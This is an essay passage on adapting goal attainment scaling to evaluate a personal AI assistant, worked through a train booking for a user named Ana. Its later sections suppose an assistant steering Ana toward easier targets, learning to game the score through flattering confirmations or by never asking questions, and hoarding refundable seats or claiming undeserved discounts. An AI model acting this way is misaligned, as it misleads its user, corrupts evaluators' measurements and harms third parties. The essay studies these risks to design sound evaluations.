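Before the assistant starts, an interviewer with no stake in its success asks Ana what would make this a good journey. The interviewer asks separately about the travelling, the money and the booking process, because people often forget things when asked only one open question. Ana says her back seizes up if she sits for long. The trains are usually too crowded to walk about in, so she needs to get off for at least 15 minutes. She would also like a cheap ticket, and she says that last time the assistant sent her six questions in the middle of a working day.

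These become her three goals, and she gives them weights of 3, 2 and 1.

| Level | Comfort: longest stretch without a 15-minute break | Cost: total fare in whole euros | Interruptions: questions Ana has to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (starting point) | More than 3 hours | More than 90 | 5 or more |
| −1 | 2 h 30 min to 3 h | 76 to 90 | 4 |
| 0 (expected level) | 2 h to 2 h 29 min | 61 to 75 | 2 or 3 |
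| +1 | 1 h 30 min to 1 h 59 min | 46 to 60 | 1 |
| +2 | Less than 1 h 30 min | 45 or less | None |

Marta's therapist had to predict how far Marta would walk, but Ana's interviewer can check a timetable to see which results are possible. The starting point for comfort and cost is the rail app's first suggestion, the fast train at €95, and the starting point for interruptions is what happened last time. The interviewer then sets the expected level about halfway between the starting point and the best available result, as the online calculator used by Berry and colleagues does.

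A second person, also unconnected with the assistant, then checks the scales, mainly to see whether the goals are compatible, because the train that is best for Ana's back may also be the most expensive. The checker should find at least one real journey that reaches the expected level for both comfort and cost. In this case one journey does, with a longest stretch of 2 hours 10 minutes and a fare of €68.

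In *Transfer of skills acquired through Cognitive Orientation to daily Occupational Performance*, a study of children with brain injuries, an independent expert used a published rating system to check how well the scales were written. A language model might be able to do some of this checking. One study in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research gave ChatGPT four scales with deliberate faults, such as vague wording and levels in the wrong order, and tried four ways of prompting it because its answers depend heavily on the prompt. Ordinary software can check the order when the levels are numbers. A person, preferably Ana, has to judge whether time between breaks is a good measure of her comfort.

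The assistant then receives Ana's original request but nothing from the interview, since finding out what she wants is part of its job. It can look at her earlier journeys or ask her questions. Each question lowers its score for interruptions, except the request for her approval before it pays.

An independent assessor scores the three goals from the ticket and the message log, without using the assistant's summary. Ana also scores them, and separately rates her satisfaction from 1 to 10. An expert panel convened by NCQA, a US organization that develops measures of health care quality, also recommended that both the clinician and the patient rate progress. Ana's assessor is in a better position than the Oxford assessors who had to score patients they had met only once, because most of what the assistant did is on record. Disagreements between Ana and the assessor are useful to examine. If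 they disagree about interruptions, for example, she may be counting notifications that didn't need an answer.

Ana rates the booking when she gets the confirmation and again the day after the journey. By then she may have found that changing trains with a suitcase hurts more than sitting. The evaluator would keep the original levels for this journey and write new ones for the next, so that a change in her standards doesn't look like a change in the assistant. People seem willing to give later ratings. *Measuring what matters* reports that in the dementia coaching trial, 86% of the goal ratings were complete after six months and 82% after a year. But users outside a trial may be less patient.

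The protocol also needs a control goal that matters to Ana but that the assistant can't affect. For example, she would like to read in peace on the way, but no train on this route has a quiet carriage. If she rates peace and quiet higher when a friendlier assistant booked the journey, her other ratings probably also partly reflect goodwill towards the assistant.

Even so, the T-score is hard to interpret without a randomized comparison. *Goal Setting and Attainment in a Randomised Controlled Trial* reports a trial of digital health tools in which people with kidney or liver disease set their goals before randomization. Similarly, once the scales for Ana's tasks are ready, a developer could randomly assign each task to one of two assistants.

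Some tasks allow an even better comparison, which no clinic could make. Two assistants can each prepare a booking for the same journey without paying, and the assessor can score both on the same scales. Levels that are too easy would then raise both assistants' scores equally, unless both reach +2. But Ana has to answer two sets of questions, and she can give a later rating only for the journey she takes.

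### Why a good score can hide the main failure

Suppose the assistant asks Ana one question and books a ticket for €42. The longest stretch without a break is 2 hours 40 minutes. It scores −1 for comfort, +2 for cost and +1 for interruptions, which gives

$$T = 50 + \frac{10 \times (3 \times (-1) + 2 \times 2 + 1 \times 1)}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 36}} = 50 + \frac{20}{4.54} = 54.4$$

The T-score is above expectation, although the assistant missed the goal that mattered most to Ana. Her weights made some difference, since the score would have been 59.1 with equal weights. But if the other two weights stayed the same, comfort would need a weight of more than 5 to bring the score below 50.

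The result may still be right, but the formula treats the weights as exchange rates, so gaining two levels on cost outweighs losing one on comfort. Ana said only that comfort mattered most, and nobody asked whether she would sit for half an hour longer to save €26. The evaluator can ask her now by showing her the €68 journey that the checker found. If she would still choose the cheaper one, the assistant served her well; otherwise, the score of 54.4 is misleading.

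The report on a single task should therefore leave out the T-score and give the separate ratings: comfort worse than expected, cost far better than expected, and interruptions better than expected. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* also scores three aspects of each answer and never averages them. T-scores are more useful for averages over many tasks, if the developer also reports how often the assistant missed the person's most important goal, because an assistant could average 54 and still miss that goal half the time.

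Some goals shouldn't be traded off against others. If a doctor has told Ana never to sit for more than three hours, that limit belongs in a separate list of requirements the booking has to meet, even if it then does worse on her other goals.

### Is it worth the time?

A COPM interview takes about 30 minutes, which is longer than Ana could take to book the train herself. An assistant may also handle dozens of small requests a week, while a therapist works on a few goals for months.

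Electronic tools have not clearly solved this. In *Evaluating the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Personalized Endpoint*, Sevinc, Escoto and colleagues randomly assigned 26 pairs of memory-clinic patients and caregivers to set goals with or without a menu of 58 goals. The first interview averaged 28.5 minutes with the menu and 27 without it, and the follow-up three months later averaged 13.8 minutes with it and 15.8 without. With 13 pairs in each group, the study could have missed a real saving of several minutes.

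*Assessing the Feasibility of Using an Electronic Platform for Personalized Outcome Assessment*, by Sevinc, Shehzad and colleagues, appears to describe the same study from the clinicians' side. Only four clinicians took part. They used GoalNav, an electronic platform with a goal menu and built-in checks, and reported 80% acceptability. Despite the checks, only 28% of the 71 scales had all five levels filled in. Several of the researchers work for Ardea Outcomes.

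Other teams have been much faster.

| Study | Time to set goals | Time to review them |
|---|---|---|
| Sevinc and colleagues, clinicians | 27 to 28.5 minutes for about three goals | 14 to 16 minutes |
| Berry and colleagues, menu and calculator | About 10 minutes per goal | Not reported |
| Stolee and colleagues, telephone | 5.6 minutes for about two goals | 3 minutes |

Berry and colleagues compare their 10 minutes with an earlier study in which setting and scaling three goals took two to four hours, but the 10 minutes is an estimate the examiner made afterwards. In *Feasibility of Goal Attainment Scaling as a patient-reported outcome measure* (Stolee, Mallinson and colleagues, 2023), researchers without clinical training telephoned 41 older patients. A second researcher checked the scales and made only minor changes, but some of the writing and checking probably happened after the call.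 Practice may also reduce the time needed. In *The use of Goal Attainment Scaling in a community health promotion initiative*, each goal took about 40 minutes at first and less as people gained experience.

Even nine minutes is too long to spend on every request, so it is best to sample. If 100 users each complete the protocol for one randomly chosen task, and T-scores have a standard deviation of 10, the average will have a margin of error of about 2 points. The interviews would take around 14 hours in total at the speed of Stolee and colleagues, or 71 hours at the speed of Sevinc and colleagues. A company that wants to compare two versions of an assistant could manage either.

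A sample like this provides very little information about how well the assistant serves Ana. One rating isn't enough, because individual scores vary a lot. The patients in the telephone study received only their usual care, yet their T-scores changed by anywhere from −20 to +41 points over six months. Sampling one of Ana's tasks a week for a year would reduce the margin of error for her average to about 2.7 points.

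Sampling has to happen after Ana sends a request and before the assistant starts work, and the assistant shouldn't be able to tell which tasks are in the sample. This timing rules out urgent requests, because Ana can't stop for an interview if she needs a taxi now. The sample would therefore overrepresent tasks that can wait.

For tasks that recur, a menu of common goals could shorten the interview. Ana could choose goals such as cost, travel time and number of questions, fill in her own numbers, and reuse the scale for her next train journey. In *Testing the Recruitment Frequency, Implementation Fidelity, and Feasibility of Outcomes*, a pilot trial of a digital activity coach for people with heart failure, every participant chose two goals from a fixed list and graded them later. But NCQA's panel warned that a menu can restrict people's choices if they can't go beyond it. A list of common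 travel goals might not include a 15-minute break on a platform, so Ana would also need a blank line to add her own.

### Could the assistant lower the target?

If the assistant helps write the scales, it can make a good score easier to reach. It might tell Ana that fares under €90 are rare on Fridays, and if she believes it, €85 will count as a good result. An honest but cautious forecast has the same effect. In the wheelchair users' study, the therapists who helped set the goals also provided the training, and 85% of the results were at the top of the scale.

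Evaluators will be increasingly tempted to have an AI system interview people about their goals, because it costs little. Yoshida (2026), in *Feasibility and User Experience of an AI-Supported mHealth Intervention*, compared AI support for setting life goals with support from an occupational therapist. An AI interviewer could also save time here, as long as it is not the assistant under test and its developer gains nothing from a high score.

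The protocol protects against low targets by using a separate interviewer, calculating the expected level from the timetable and having someone else check it. NCQA's panel also suggested using clinicians' T-scores to monitor how they set goals. A developer could do this too, but a rising average might mean that the levels have become easier or that the assistant has improved. Running an old version of the assistant on some of the new tasks would help distinguish the two. If the old version's average has also risen, the levels have probably become easier.

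These protections are weaker for tasks without a timetable. If Ana wants a letter to her sister that sounds warm but doesn't promise a visit, nobody can list the possible letters and find the midpoint. The expected level is a guess, so comparing two assistants' drafts on the same scale is safer than interpreting either score alone.

An independent interviewer also cannot undo months of influence. If the assistant has already persuaded Ana that three hours without a break is normal, she will bring that belief to the interview. The interviewer could at least compare her new scales with her old ones, see that her expectations had fallen, and ask why.

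### What if developers train on the score?

Clinics can face pressure to inflate goal scores too, because a clinician whose pay depends on goals met has a reason to set easy ones. In *Standardised approach to measuring goal-based outcomes among older disabled adults*, Giovannetti, Clair and colleagues tested goal-based measures with 229 people at seven US sites. Of those with a result, 73% met their goal. The researchers suggest such measures could fill a gap in payment schemes that reward good care.

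But a clinician treats a limited number of patients, has professional standards, and may not want to cheat. Training an AI system on a score takes a great many attempts and reinforces whatever raises the score, even if nobody intended it. On Ana's scales, an assistant could learn never to ask questions, because that earns +2 for interruptions. It could learn to focus on cheap fares if they are easier to find than good breaks. If Ana's own ratings count, it could learn to write confirmations that put her in a good mood.

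The best reply is to use the protocol as an audit and train the assistant on something else. The audit stops being informative if developers keep adjusting the assistant until its score improves, because that is a slower way of training on the audit. Using new tasks and new users each time would make such tuning harder.

A developer who does want to train on goal scores should at least use ratings made after the journey, backed by the assessor's reading of the records. In the shopping experiment, later ratings worked much better than immediate ones, but those training ratings came from simulated users and didn't use personal scales. Nobody seems to have trained an assistant on goal attainment scores, so we don't know how quickly it would learn to exploit them.

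### What about harm to other people?

Suppose the assistant reserves refundable seats on four trains, waits to see which fare drops, and cancels the other three the night before. Ana gets her cheap ticket and rates the result +2, but other passengers have been told those trains were full. Or suppose the assistant claims a discount she isn't entitled to. She might not know about either, and might not object if she did, so we can't rely on her rating to protect people who have no say in it.

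Fixed limits have to be outside the personal scale. They would be the same for every user and have only two levels, kept or broken, which the assessor would check from the log. The evaluator would report a broken limit separately, so that no saving on the fare could make up for it. Guan and colleagues include similar bounds in their definition of personalized alignment. Some limits would also protect Ana, such as a ban on paying without her approval.

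Goal attainment scaling does not help in choosing the limits. Clinics can rely on the law and professional codes, but no such code settles whether an assistant may hold four refundable seats when the rail company's terms allow it. Any fixed list of limits will also miss cases, so the assessor needs a way to report harm nobody anticipated.

The hardest tasks to evaluate are those meant to affect another person. If Ana asks the assistant to persuade her brother to host their mother for Christmas, a message that makes him feel guilty might achieve every goal on her scale without breaking any obvious rule. The evaluator would have to ask her brother whether the message put unfair pressure on him.
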